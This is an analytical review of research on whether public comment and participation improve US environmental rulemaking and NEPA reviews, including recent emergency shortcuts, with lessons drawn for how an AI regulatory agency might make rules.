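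The researchers compared 720 campaigns with 417 comments that companies and other organisations had written for themselves. The EPA acknowledged the two kinds about equally often (81% and 79%), but it referred to each organisation's comment 14 times on average and to each campaign only three times. The researchers also checked whether the final rule had changed as each comment requested, on five points such as which businesses it covered and when it took effect. The match rate was 42% for organisations and 26% for campaigns.

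That gap may be partly due to what each side asked for. In their campaigns, supporters of regulation mostly asked for stricter rules, while regulated companies often asked for lighter requirements or more time. An agency might find it easier to grant a later deadline than a tighter pollution limit, regardless of who asks or how many letters it receives.

Judge-Lord raises a deeper objection in *Policy Influence*, pointing out that the same organisation may send both technical comments and form letters. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, has lawyers who write long technical submissions and a digital team that organises form letters. If the EPA grants a request in the lawyers' submission, Balla and colleagues' method counts this as a success for the technical comment, even if the letters helped persuade officials to take it seriously. Judge-Lord therefore grouped organisations into coalitions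 and checked whether each coalition got the policy it wanted.

Even with this fairer test, Judge-Lord found little evidence that campaigns directly made a coalition more successful. Coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them, and legislators were more likely to get involved when advocacy groups had mobilised the public. But public interest coalitions ran most of the campaigns, and those legislators sided disproportionately with coalitions led by business. Much of the attention that a group spent heavily to attract could therefore help its opponents.

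Campaigns may still work better than these results suggest. Groups choose when to run campaigns, and if they do so only when they expect to lose, the campaigns will look useless even when they make the loss smaller. But agencies play down the effect of comment volume. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau replied to several campaigns that it had to base its decisions on "the facts and the law" in the whole record. This suggests that a million identical letters about dangerous models would probably influence AI rules less than one well-documented account of how a safety test failed.

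### Who takes part, and when

Rossi and Stack (2023), in *Representative Rulemaking*, argue that industry voices dominate most rulemakings and that in many of them no citizens or public interest groups take part. Fan and Yao cite an earlier study by Yackee and Yackee, which found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. For environmental impact statements, Ulibarri and colleagues cite evidence that agencies are more likely to give substantive answers to organised groups than to individual residents.

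Fan and Yao argue that much of this inequality arises before the agency reads any comments. To comment well, someone who lives beside a refinery has to find the relevant paragraph in perhaps 200 pages, work out what it would require and propose something better before the deadline.

The researchers' own data on whose comments succeed is too limited to help much. Among heavily discussed obligations, organisations outnumbered individuals on 87% of those that the EPA only reworded and on 57% of those that it changed in substance. Only 15 obligations were in the reworded group, so this difference is weak evidence that organisations win smaller changes. The researchers also had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it. Under a stricter method, organisations were in the majority on only four of 111 obligations.

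Working together may help smaller groups. In the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar presents research that found that coalitions of different types of organisations change policy.

Much of the important participation also takes place outside the comment period. In *Deliberative Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2021) followed 125 rules from start to finish at the EPA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Federal Communications Commission, from the early 1980s to 2009. All three agencies talked with interested groups far more than the law required, both before the proposal and after the comment period, and these discussions affected the rules. The agencies did this so differently that the researchers warn against generalizing from any one of them, a caution that applies to the many studies that cover only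 the EPA.

If a chemical company persuades the EPA to drop a costly test before the agency publishes a proposed rule, the proposed and final rules will be identical on that point, and a study comparing the two will miss the company's influence. Such studies probably miss influence most often when it comes from the companies with the most access.

Wagner and colleagues studied an EPA programme that dealt with rules about testing chemicals, a closer parallel to AI model testing than most environmental rules. They thought the deliberations there and at the workplace safety agency could "charitably be described as problematic, if not dysfunctional", for somewhat opposite reasons, and saw more promise in the communications agency's approach. An AI agency could consult widely and still hear mainly from the companies it regulates, unless it sought out other people before writing its proposal.

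### A changed decision can be a worse one

In an opinion piece for an Arizona newspaper, Stava, Emerson and colleagues wrote that their research shows public comment leads government to "make better decisions". Their evidence was that agencies had made substantive changes to nearly two-thirds of the projects. But counting changes doesn't show whether they were improvements. For example, an agency might move a mine's access road away from a campsite and into a wetland because campers commented and nobody mentioned the wetland. The agency would credit the public for the change, even though the new route might do more damage.

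It can be hard even to say which way a decision moved. Of the 21 rules in Balla and colleagues' study, 18 became stricter in some parts and more lenient in others. A company might welcome a later deadline but resent a new monitoring duty, while an environmental group might feel the reverse.

An unchanged draft isn't proof of failure either, because officials may have studied the problem well, heard the main objections early and written a proposal that survived criticism. Changing such a draft just to look responsive would improve the agency's score in most of these studies but might produce a worse rule.

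The break-even model concerns how much better a rule would have to become to justify waiting for comments. These comparisons can't supply that number because they measure how much the text changed, not how much good the rule did. Some researchers have tried to measure the harm itself. One study, listed by the Stegner Center at the University of Utah's law school, concluded that full EISs reduced the environmental impacts of oil and gas projects more than shorter reviews did. But that result covers the whole review, and public comment is only one part of it.

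## Whether participation leads to better results

The ideal way to test whether public participation protects rivers would be to compare similar rivers whose managers did and did not consult the public, and test the water years later. Such comparisons are hard to arrange, so most researchers have instead read hundreds of published case studies, scored each on a common scale and looked for patterns, a method called a case survey. The scores mostly cover how participants fared or how strict the final plan was, rather than whether the water became cleaner.

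### Scoring 239 American cases

Beierle and Cayford concluded in *Democracy in Practice* that public participation had improved American environmental policy over thirty years. They screened more than 1,800 case studies, kept 239 and coded each for more than 100 attributes. The cases ranged from ordinary public hearings to long negotiations between companies and campaigners. *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* (Beierle and Cayford, 2001) uses the same data and gives the scores on five goals.

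| Goal | Cases scoring low | Cases scoring high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Educating participants | 9% | 77% |
| Improving the quality of the decision | 18% | 68% |
| Resolving conflict | 21% | 61% |
| Bringing public values into the decision | 15% | 58% |
| Building trust in the agency | 41% | 45% |

"Quality" here covers contributions such as providing useful information, catching a mistake, or finding a new option that satisfied more people, not measurements of pollution or wildlife. Every case involved some participation, so the survey can't show how the same decisions would have turned out without it. Beierle and Cayford also found some bias toward successful cases but concluded that it didn't change their main results.

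The scores cover only the people who took part, who were often few. Participants resembled the wider public in income, education and similar respects in only about a quarter of cases, and only about a quarter of cases did well at informing people outside the process. Trust that grows among participants may therefore never spread to the rest of the community.

About half of the cases were negotiations, mediations or other processes that sought consensus. These did better on all five goals than hearings, workshops and other looser methods, but they were less representative and consulted outsiders less. Some also reached agreement by avoiding part of the conflict. In 36% of the 73 consensus cases that resolved a conflict, the group had excluded someone, lost its dissenters or set an issue aside.

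Such agreements can fail later. Near Rochester, New York, eleven people chosen by the state agreed, with little outside input, on a plan to control deer. Protesters came to the press conference, opponents went to court and delayed the plan, and two households that supported the plan found fake pipe bombs on their property.

The best scores therefore came from a process quite unlike notice and comment. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that ordinary comment procedures are open to the public but "may or may not influence decision outcomes".

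### Stricter plans, and who wanted them

A European research group has built a larger database of 307 cases from Western democracies. *Learning in participatory environmental governance* (Newig, Jager and colleagues, 2019) describes its three measures of participation: how intensively people communicated, how much power they had over the decision, and how broad a range of people took part. The main outcome is the environmental standard of the resulting plan, permit or law, so a strict river plan could score well even if nobody carried it out.

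In *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, Jager, Challies and colleagues (2019) found that most of the correlations between more participation and stricter decisions largely disappeared once they controlled for what the authority in charge had wanted. A city keen to restore a river may invite anglers and residents to help plan the work, but it might have written a strict plan without them.

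Two features still mattered after this adjustment. Decisions were stricter when participants had real influence over them and when people deliberated, exchanging reasons instead of just stating positions. Decisions were weaker where groups that wanted to exploit a resource were well represented. The presence of citizens made no significant difference to conservation but was associated with better protection of health.

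The group's later work is more favourable to participation. *Pathways to Implementation* (2020) found that participation generally had a positive effect on environmental standards, especially where people communicated intensively and had power to decide. It attributed the effect to participants' views converging and to their becoming better able to deal with the problem. Yet Newig and colleagues, using the same database, had found no significant environmental benefit from any of their three measures of learning, including capacity building. The two studies used different statistical models and combined the measures differently. The link between participation and stricter environmental standards is therefore better supported than any particular explanation of it.

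Rose, Newig and Jager (2025), in *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?*, divided 303 of these decisions by how long the problem would last. Participation helped with both long-term and short-term problems, but in different ways. The long-term result was unexpected because research in Finland had found citizens more short-sighted than senior administrators. For problems lasting decades, such as nuclear waste or the loss of a species, decisions were stricter when deliberation was intensive, and the balance of environmental and economic interests among participants made no difference. For short-term problems, the balance of interests mattered and deliberation did not.

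*Can participation improve environmental governance?* (Newig, Kochskämper and colleagues, 2017) examined three water-planning processes. It found that the most effective plans and the best implementation came from the process with two-way discussion and good facilitation, in which local groups also made voluntary commitments. Trust and knowledge improved in all three, even those with less effective plans.

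Deliberation seems to help more than just collecting views, but several American studies that Newig and colleagues cite found that participants need time to learn and build capacity. An AI agency with three months to write a rule could easily collect comments, but it might struggle to get engineers, campaigners and company lawyers to persuade each other.

### Negotiated rulemaking

The US government has tried early, two-way participation through negotiated rulemaking. An agency forms a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff, which tries to agree on a rule before the agency proposes one. If the committee reaches consensus, the agency usually publishes the agreed text and takes comments as normal. Congress endorsed the method in 1990, and its supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits.

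Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested both promises. Agencies had completed only 35 negotiated rules by the end of 1996, fewer than one in a thousand final rules. The EPA had made twelve of them, more than any other agency. An earlier study had compared four of the EPA's negotiated rules with a sample of its more substantial rules and reported that negotiation saved eleven months. Coglianese extended the comparison to the rest of the EPA's negotiated rules.

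| EPA rules | Average days | Median days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison sample from the earlier study | 1,108 | 872 |
| Four negotiated rules, from the earlier study | 778 | 868 |
| All 12 completed negotiated rules | 1,013 | 777 |
| Those 12 plus three unfinished ones | 1,129 | 1,104 |

Including all twelve rules reduced the average saving to about three months. The saving disappeared when Coglianese added the three unfinished rules and counted them as if the EPA had issued them at the end of 1996. Even three months may be an overestimate, because Coglianese measured from the agency's announcement that it would negotiate, whereas the earlier study had used internal files that often began months before. Negotiation also took more of officials' working time.

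The record on lawsuits was worse. Supporters had believed that opponents challenged 80% of EPA rules in court, and they compared negotiated rules with that figure. Coglianese traced it to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it. The actual rate was about 26% for all EPA rules from 1987 to 1991, and 35% for significant rules under two major statutes. Opponents challenged six of the twelve negotiated rules.

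Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation leads to more lawsuits. Even if each rule had only a 35% chance of being challenged, six or more of the twelve would be challenged about one time in five. The result is stronger evidence against a government report's claim that negotiation cut the rate to 20%, because at that rate six or more challenges would occur only about one time in fifty.

Both participants in rule negotiations and groups left out of them have sued over the resulting rules. An asbestos industry group signed a limited statement of consensus on a rule about asbestos in schools, then challenged the rule and lost. The EPA negotiated its rule on cleaner petrol with oil companies, car makers and environmental groups, and one report called the deal "nearly litigation-proof". Within ten days of the final rule's publication, an oil industry association from the committee had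 sued. An association of tank truck companies that had not been on the committee sued later, objecting to being liable for the fuel they carried. Drivers complained about prices and headaches, and the World Trade Organization ruled against the part on foreign refiners. Beierle and Cayford think the petrol negotiation arguably produced a more cost-effective rule than the usual process would have. An AI agency that negotiated a testing rule with the largest developers could likewise be sued by smaller ones.

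Philip Harter, a lawyer who did much to develop negotiated rulemaking, called Coglianese's findings "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed". He argued that dating rules from public notices made negotiation look slow, because some agencies had published proposals before they decided to negotiate. Coglianese replied that he had not counted that earlier time. But Harter was right that Congress had delayed one of the twelve rules, on leaks from chemical plants, by rewriting the Clean Air Act. Most of the objections in the lawsuit over that rule also concerned parts that the committee had never negotiated. Without that rule, the average time falls to about 940 days, and five of the remaining eleven rules were challenged in court. Negotiation then looks somewhat faster, but there is still no sign that it reduces lawsuits. Congress can delay ordinary rules too, so removing only a negotiated one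 tilts the comparison in favour of negotiation.

*Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (Coglianese, 2001) continued the argument, maintaining that the method's promises "remain unfulfilled". The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* reports that studies have reached different conclusions about its effects on time and litigation. Neither measures the quality of the rules. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* raises this problem, noting that the only study at the time to compare negotiated rules with ordinary ones had examined only time and litigation.

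### Laws that limit harm and laws that require study

Many critics of NEPA share Mechanick's preference for laws that limit a harm over laws that require a study. *What “Substantive vs. Procedural” Misses* (2025), from the US think tank FAI, sets out their argument. They point out that air pollution has fallen by 77% since the Clean Air Act, a substantive law, took effect, while the economy has grown nearly threefold, and they argue that a procedural law such as NEPA guarantees no environmental benefit.

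The 77% figure compares before and after, so it isn't a causal estimate either. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway as industries changed and engines improved. But when a law limits a pollutant, researchers can measure that pollutant the same way in every city and every year. NEPA applies to things as different as a bridge and a grazing plan, and no single unit covers the damage each might do. The lack of a comparable figure for NEPA is therefore weak evidence that it has no effect.

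The Clean Air Act may have succeeded partly because it was exempt from NEPA. *The National Environmental Policy Act* (Hudson 2023) describes how cement makers challenged new emission standards in the early 1970s, arguing that the EPA should have written an environmental impact statement for them. Hudson points out that opponents of regulation could have used this requirement to delay standards endlessly. The court avoided imposing it, and in 1974 Congress exempted all action under the Clean Air Act from NEPA. Hudson opposes repealing or rewriting NEPA, but calls its broad mandate a "double-edged sword" for this reason.

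However, the EPA still had to take public comments on its air rules. The fall in pollution shows that strict limits can work alongside notice and comment, but not that the comments made the limits work better.

FAI doubts that the contrast explains everything. California's environmental review law goes further than NEPA by forbidding agencies to approve a project with significant impacts if a feasible alternative would avoid them, yet it has still become a major obstacle to housing, public transport and energy projects. One likely reason is that opponents can argue for years about what is "feasible", whereas a limit on tonnes of sulphur leaves less to dispute. If so, the precision of a duty matters as well as whether it limits harm. An AI law that required developers to store a model's files on machines that meet a named security standard would be much easier to enforce quickly than one that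 required them to keep the risk of model theft "as low as feasible".

Defenders of procedure reply that it prevents harms that don't appear in any dataset. Hudson recalls that Congress passed NEPA partly because agencies lacked environmental information and so left it out of their decisions. For example, an engineer who knows that the agency must publish a road's effects may reject a route through a marsh before anyone outside the office sees the proposal, leaving no record that the marsh was ever in danger.

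This surely happens sometimes, but defenders can't show how often by pointing to a lack of records. Critics have the same difficulty with the "invisible graveyard" of projects that developers never proposed.

### What it would take to measure NEPA's effect

None of the studies described here estimates how much better or worse the environment would be without NEPA. The oil and gas study that found lower impacts after full statements compared one level of review with another, rather than with no review. Zapatka and Landau blame scattered and often unreadable agency records for how little researchers know about the law's effectiveness. The lack of evidence extends beyond NEPA. *How do environmental governance processes shape evaluation of outcomes by stakeholders?* describes the claimed links between participation and social or ecological results as "often presumed, but rarely proven".

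The most convincing study would be a randomised trial. Officials would randomly assign proposed projects to no review, a technical study alone, or the same study plus public comment. Comparing the last two groups would isolate the effect of participation, which the existing research on NEPA mostly can't do. Inspectors who didn't know each project's group would measure water, habitat and wildlife for several years. The researchers would have to follow every proposal from the start, as Biber suggests. They would also have to count effects away from the site, because a review that stops a wind farm may help local birds but keep a gas plant running elsewhere.

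Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 20% of projects cause serious damage without review and 15% do with it. Researchers would need about 900 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Even two groups would use up nearly all the projects for which agencies completed environmental impact statements from 2010 to 2024. Agencies write far more environmental assessments, so a trial could use those projects instead, but they are smaller and presumably cause serious damage less often, so the groups would have to be bigger. Congress would also have to change the law, and people living near an unreviewed project might reasonably object to its being chosen at random.

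Researchers could instead look for cases where something close to chance decides which projects get a review. If an agency requires an assessment for solar farms above a certain size, farms just above that size should resemble those just below it. Comparing the two groups works only if developers don't shrink their projects to avoid the review, which some would want to do.

Another approach is to compare many decisions of one type, such as the federal rules that designate critical habitat, the areas an endangered species needs. Zapatka and Landau cite *Does NEPA Help or Harm ESA Critical Habitat Designations?* (Ruple, Tanana and Williams, 2020), which assesses more than 600 of these rules. Habitat rules with and without NEPA review are much more alike than a dam and a power line, but comparing them can still mislead, depending on why only some were reviewed. If officials review the most disputed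 habitats, NEPA will look slow and troublesome, and if they review the ones where they have the best data, it will look effective. To learn whether the review helped the species, researchers would also have to count the animals afterwards, because a larger protected area doesn't guarantee a larger population.

An AI agency would write far too few rules to run a randomized trial of participation on them. It might instead test participation on smaller, more frequent decisions, such as its reviews of companies' safety plans. It could ask outside experts to comment on a random half of the plans, then check later which plans had missed a serious failure.

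## What happens when governments skip or shorten the procedure

Agencies skip public comment often enough to allow a rough comparison of rules issued with and without it, though nobody has run a randomised trial. If comments improve rules or protect them in court, rules issued without comment should need correction or fail in court more often. The comparison is rough because agencies choose when to skip the procedure, and they do so for trivial corrections as well as emergencies.

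### The good cause exception and interim final rules

An agency can claim good cause on three grounds. Taking comments may be impracticable because the danger is immediate. A government manual from 1947 gives the example of an air accident investigation that shows a safety rule needs changing at once. Comments may be unnecessary, for example when a court has struck down a regulation and the agency only has to delete it. Taking comments may also be contrary to the public interest, as when advance notice of a price freeze would lead shops to raise prices before it starts. Courts treat the exception as "essentially an emergency procedure" and often reject agencies' claims.

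Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, describe how agencies skip the usual steps. An interim final rule takes effect immediately, and the agency then takes comments and is supposed to answer them in a second final rule. A direct final rule takes effect only if nobody objects; otherwise the agency withdraws it and starts the normal procedure. Direct final rules therefore work for harmless corrections but not for a contested AI safety rule, which one company could stop by sending a letter. An agency can also issue a final rule without taking comments at any stage.

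In 2012, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that agencies had issued 35% of their 568 major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal. They did the same with 44% of about 30,000 smaller rules. *Open Minds and Harmless Errors* (Hickman and Thomson, 2016) describes what happened next to 123 of the major rules. Agencies asked for comments afterwards on 77 of them. For 51 of those 77, or about two-thirds, they issued a new final rule that answered the comments, often with changes. Those 51 were 41% of the 123 rules.

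Smaller rules may fare worse. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a 2020 count by Dan Bosch of the American Action Forum, a think tank. Bosch found that agencies had never finalised about 60% of the interim final rules they had published since the early 1990s.

In the break-even model, for a ten-year rule that comments would improve by 50%, acting first was better than waiting only if the chance of a real revision was above about 76%. Even for major rules, agencies followed up only 66% of the time, and some of those follow-ups changed nothing. An interim final rule therefore looks like a poor choice when the rule should last a decade, unless something such as an expiry date forces the agency to return to it. Failing to revise a two-year rule matters much less.

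If an agency had no good cause to skip advance comment, a court can cancel its interim rule. Courts disagree about what to do with the second rule, which the agency issued after reading the comments. Hickman and Thomson found that some courts cancel it too, because otherwise agencies would have little reason to take comments first. Some accept late comments as a full substitute, and others ask whether the agency kept an open mind. Hickman and Thomson would have courts presume that the second rule is invalid and let the agency prove otherwise, for example by showing how it responded to comments. The Supreme Court was more lenient in 2020, when it suggested that an agency meets the notice requirement if its interim rule contains everything a proposal would and the agency later answers the comments.

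### Do faster rules lose in court more often?

*Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* (Carrigan and Mills, 2019) examines economically significant rules that agencies sent to the White House budget office between 2007 and 2010. Courts were more than seven percentage points more likely to set aside at least part of a rule when the time from submission to final rule was one standard deviation shorter.

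This doesn't show that skipping comments causes losses in court. A short comment period, quick replies or a quick White House review would each shorten the measured time. Some rules also move fast because Congress has set a deadline or a president is about to leave office, and opponents may be especially eager to sue over those rules. The years 2007 to 2010 also include a financial crisis and a change of president.

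How an agency organises its staff could matter too. Carrigan and Mills found that agencies finished rules faster when they brought economists, lawyers and technical experts together at the start. Each extra type of specialist was associated with a fall of more than 30% in the number of days taken. They argue that this structure speeds up rulemaking and that the speed then makes the rules more vulnerable in court, and a statistical test supports this explanation. But a lawyer who has helped to write a rule may also be worse at spotting its flaws than one who first sees it as a finished draft. In that case the structure would cause the court losses directly, not through speed, and the agency could fix the problem by adding one reviewer who did not help to write the rule.

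Even if speed does cause the losses, the effect is much smaller than in the break-even model, which gave the fast rule a 0.6 chance of surviving and the slow one 0.9. If the fast rule's chance were 0.83 instead, a two-year rule would still have to become about twice as good to justify a 13-month wait. This is only a rough guide, because a standard deviation may be more or less than 13 months, but fear of losing in court looks like a weak reason to delay a short-lived rule.

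### Rules without prior comment since 2025

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that about 31% of the final rules the second Trump administration issued through July 2025 had skipped notice and comment. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite this figure as evidence of a broad effort to limit participation. The figure is no higher than the GAO's figures for 2003 to 2010, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of rules. Hart-Curran and Kranz's better evidence is the reasons agencies gave for skipping comments, some of which were new.

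| Rule | Reason for skipping comments | Result by mid-June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later deadlines for methane limits on oil and gas sites | The change was too small to need comments | The agency finalised the rule, and the court declared the challenge to the interim version moot |
| Later deadlines for steelworks emissions | Companies faced problems complying | The agency finalised the rule, and a court heard both challenges together but had not ruled |
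| New process for immigration appeals | It concerned internal procedure and foreign affairs | A court cancelled the parts that fell outside the exceptions, and the government appealed |
| Repeal of a water limit for shower heads | The president had ordered it | Nobody sued |
| Commercial fishing in an Atlantic marine monument | The president's proclamation left no choice | Challenge pending |

The methane case shows how an agency can skip advance comment on a rule and benefit from it without having to defend the shortcut. The EPA extended the deadlines in July 2025, took comments afterward, and issued the second final rule in December. The court then dismissed the case against the first rule without deciding whether the EPA had good cause. Delay usually helps plaintiffs in environmental cases, but here it helped the agency. By the time of the dismissal, companies had had four months of relief,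 and environmental groups had to start again with a suit against the second rule.

The EPA also changed its position on emissions from coke ovens, which make fuel for steelworks. In July 2025 it delayed new standards without taking comments first, saying the deadlines were infeasible. Later that year it withdrew the delay because it no longer expected companies to have serious trouble complying. In November the president exempted all coke ovens for two years, citing unproven technology. Hart-Curran and Kranz think ordinary notice and comment might have produced one reasoned answer. Comments could well have corrected the EPA's first claim, but the president might have granted the exemption anyway, because he used a separate national security power that doesn't require them.

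The White House has also told agencies to repeal, without seeking public comment, any regulations they consider unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. Few have done so. Hart-Curran and Kranz think such repeals would be legally risky, because an agency that reinterprets a law usually still has choices about what to do next.

### Environmental review without the usual comments

The rollback of NEPA procedures gives a more direct test, because agencies changed the process while similar kinds of projects kept coming in for review. On 25 February 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversaw NEPA, published an interim rule removing its NEPA regulations and took comments for 30 days. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) reports about 108,385 submissions, of which about 90,123 were form letters and about 457 were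 unique. None changed the council's conclusion, and it finalised the removal "without changes" on 8 January 2026.

The Council had left little for commenters to influence. It argued that it had lost the power to bind other agencies when President Trump revoked a 1977 order, so evidence that the regulations worked well was irrelevant. It still answered the substantive objections at length, which will help if someone sues. This looks much like Elliott's description of public comment as a way of compiling a record for judges.

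The Interior Department made the largest cut in time. In April 2025, after the president declared a national energy emergency, the department announced in *Department of the Interior Implements Emergency Permitting Procedures* that it would reduce a multi-year process to "just 28 days at most". The limit is 28 days for an environmental impact statement and 14 for an environmental assessment. The eligible energy sources include oil, coal, uranium and geothermal energy but not wind or solar. Developers have to request the fast procedure, and S&P Global reported that the research firm ClearView had told its clients some developers might hesitate until permits had survived in federal court.

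In July 2025, Interior also used an interim final rule to drop its requirement to take public comments on draft environmental impact statements. It finalised the change in February 2026 (Beck, 2026, *Interior Department Finalizes NEPA Rollback For Public Lands*). Two environmental groups had sued in December, and the court had not ruled as of the last docket entries, from March (Hefter, 2026, *Center For Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of the Interior*). *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI* (Gerard, 2026) reports that officials had already stopped seeking comments on some drafts, including drafts for a Nevada mining project and for oil leasing in Alaska's Cook Inlet.

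### A uranium mine and a power line

The first project to go through the fast procedure was Velvet-Wood, a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah that last produced ore in 1984. Interior approved it in May 2025 after 11 days of review, according to E&E News' *An 11-day NEPA review*. The 28-day limit covers only Interior's own duties, so the company, Anfield Energy, still needed permission from the state. Anfield broke ground on 6 November, according to World Nuclear News' *Anfield breaks ground at Utah uranium mine*. In the San Juan Record's *Groundbreaking held for Velvet-Wood mine*, a director said that permitting had taken more than a year and that production would begin in the second half of 2026.

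By the end of August 2026, 15 months after the federal approval, Anfield had carried out its first underground blast but had not announced ore production. Lacostales (2026), in *Anfield Energy Conducts First Velvet-Wood Underground Blast in Roughly Four Decades*, reports that much of the old mine was still flooded. The company planned 60 days of water testing, followed by up to three months of pumping, ending in early 2027. It was also trying to raise at least $50 million to reopen the mill that would process the ore, according to Tomesco (2026), in *SW US*.

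The short assessment may have saved Anfield many months if an ordinary one would have taken a year, because the company could not start work without approval. But flooding and money then became the obstacles, and no review procedure could remove them. Velvet-Wood was also an easy case, because the company was reopening an old mine under an updated version of a 1981 plan.

Permitting went much less smoothly for a 226-mile power line in Nebraska. The Nebraska Public Power District, a public utility, needed a permit from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service because the line could harm an endangered beetle. A court had cancelled part of an earlier permit in 2020. Since 2023 the Service had been consulting tribes and historical groups about burial grounds and wagon trails along the route, as the law on historic preservation requires. In August 2025 the utility asked to use emergency procedures instead.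 These give tribes and preservation officials seven days to comment, or less if the agency decides there isn't time, and the rule doesn't mention historical groups. The Service took almost five months to agree. Its *Emergency Permitting Approved for Nebraska Transmission Line to Boost Energy Reliability* (2026) presented the change as a way to speed up construction. The Service then ended the consultation and issued the permit in February 2026.

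A tribe, landowners and other opponents sued in March, and on 8 June a judge blocked the permit while the case continued, for reasons given in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order on Petitioners' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The judge refused to second-guess the president's declaration of an emergency, and she found no fault with the general guidance that let agencies rely on it. But the emergency procedure applies only to a project that is an "essential and immediate response" to the emergency, and the Service never discussed whether the power line was one in its five-page approval letter.

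The Service might have avoided this loss with a page of explanation, but "immediate" would have been hard to defend because planners had identified the need for the line in 2012 and the utility expected construction to take two years. The utility estimated that stopping all work for a year would cost it $100 million, although the judge thought the utility had brought some of that on itself by starting early. It planned to keep building where the beetle doesn't live, according to Flatwater Free Press' *A massive power line through the Sandhills won approval*. The opponents' lawyer said the consultation had been making good progress when the Service stopped it.

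### Official claims and independent evidence

The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms*, from mid-2026, lists more than 6,100 approved oil and gas drilling permits, 76 coal-related permits and 195 new categorical exclusions that agencies have adopted. It says that Interior "can permit" projects in under 28 days under the emergency procedure, but not how many projects have been approved that way. The drilling total can't substitute for that number, because it includes permits that officials might have approved just as quickly under the old rules.

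There is little independent evidence. In March 2026, E&E News reported that it was too early for the new policies to have led to the opening of any major energy project. Ted Boling, a lawyer who spent decades working on permitting in government, said that officials had not released enough data to show whether the process was faster overall. The December lawsuit against Interior listed nine mining, oil and gas projects that the department had reviewed without public comment, but the plaintiffs had chosen those examples to support their case.

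Alex Herrgott, who runs a group that lobbies for faster permitting, said developers were reaching the draft stage of an environmental impact statement 30% to 50% sooner. He also described a project that two agencies had to review because it affected salmon, which live in both rivers and the sea. The agencies saved eight months by doing their reviews at the same time instead of one after the other. Gas pipeline approvals also sped up, in the period after the environmental review was complete, although that wait had been unusually long under President Biden. Neither the simultaneous reviews nor the faster pipeline approvals required officials to stop listening to the public, which suggests that an agency should look for idle time before it cuts the comment period.

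Boling expects agencies that skip public comment to be "flying blind in court", because they may first hear of a problem from a plaintiff. They may also find it harder to argue that opponents should have raised a point earlier, since they never asked for comments.

It will take longer to learn whether the faster reviews let through more harmful projects. Xuereb (2026) warns in *The Price of Speed* that speed shifts risk to the public, citing the 1969 oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, which happened the year before NEPA became law. The government had let Union Oil drill with 239 feet of protective casing instead of the required 300, and had issued its platform permits without a hearing. More than three million gallons of oil escaped. But a hearing might not have helped. Officials held one on another company's permit in the same area, heard many objections, and approved the permit about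 two months later. Enforcing the 300-foot casing requirement would have been a more direct safeguard.

### Which shortcuts have held up

Shortcuts have worked best when the agency had a recognised exception, gave reasons specific to the case, and answered comments soon afterwards. They have also survived when nobody had much reason to sue. For example, the government used a shortcut to repeal a limit on shower heads, but almost all shower heads already met that limit, so the legality of the shortcut remains untested.

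When people have sued, a president's instruction has not been enough to justify an agency's action. In December 2025 a federal court cancelled a halt on wind energy approvals because agencies had offered little justification beyond the president's order, and that decision now stands, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes*. Another court blocked the Interior Department's extra layers of review for wind and solar projects on similar grounds, as Nossaman's *District Court Enjoins Enforcement of Anti-Renewable Energy Policies* explains. Those agencies were slowing projects down, but the Nebraska judge required the same kind of justification from an agency that was speeding one up.

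Reusing an old review is risky if the new project is different. In 2026, the Interior Department's own appeals board suspended the approval of the first data centre on federal land, in Nevada, because officials had relied on a review of a solar power plant. The board thought they had probably violated NEPA, according to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*. An AI agency that reused its assessment of one model for a much more capable successor might face the same objection.

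An AI agency could have a strong claim to good cause after a specific event. If investigators found that people were using a newly released model to break into hospital networks, an interim rule requiring a particular safeguard would closely resemble the air accident example. The general speed of AI progress would be a weaker reason because it always applies, and a judge could fairly ask why the agency had not proposed the rule a year earlier.

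## How AI rules have been made, and who was heard

Several governments have already made rules for AI, so we can check how much of the delay came from consultation. In the cases below, consultation clearly delayed only the EU's code of practice, by about ten weeks. Vetoes, bargaining with companies and missing technical standards caused longer delays. None of these rules went through US notice and comment, so the drafters did not have to answer every significant comment knowing that a court might review their answers. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how long an AI rule would take under that procedure.

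| Rule | Starting point | Takes effect | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | First draft, 14 November 2024 | Related duties apply, 2 August 2025 | 8½ |
| EU amendment postponing high-risk duties | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 8 |
| California's SB 53 | Rewritten bill, July 2025 | 1 January 2026 | about 6 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed by the legislature, 12 June 2025 | January 2027 | about 18½ |
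| China's interim measures on generative AI | Draft, 11 April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 |
| White House accord | Signed, 29 September 2026 | First deadline, 31 December 2026 | 3 |

The counts start at different points. New York's starts when the legislature passed the bill and includes about a year that the final law gave companies to prepare. The White House accord has no public draft to count from.

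### A code written in public drafts

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models and leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They split into four working groups and could comment at each meeting or in writing within two weeks.

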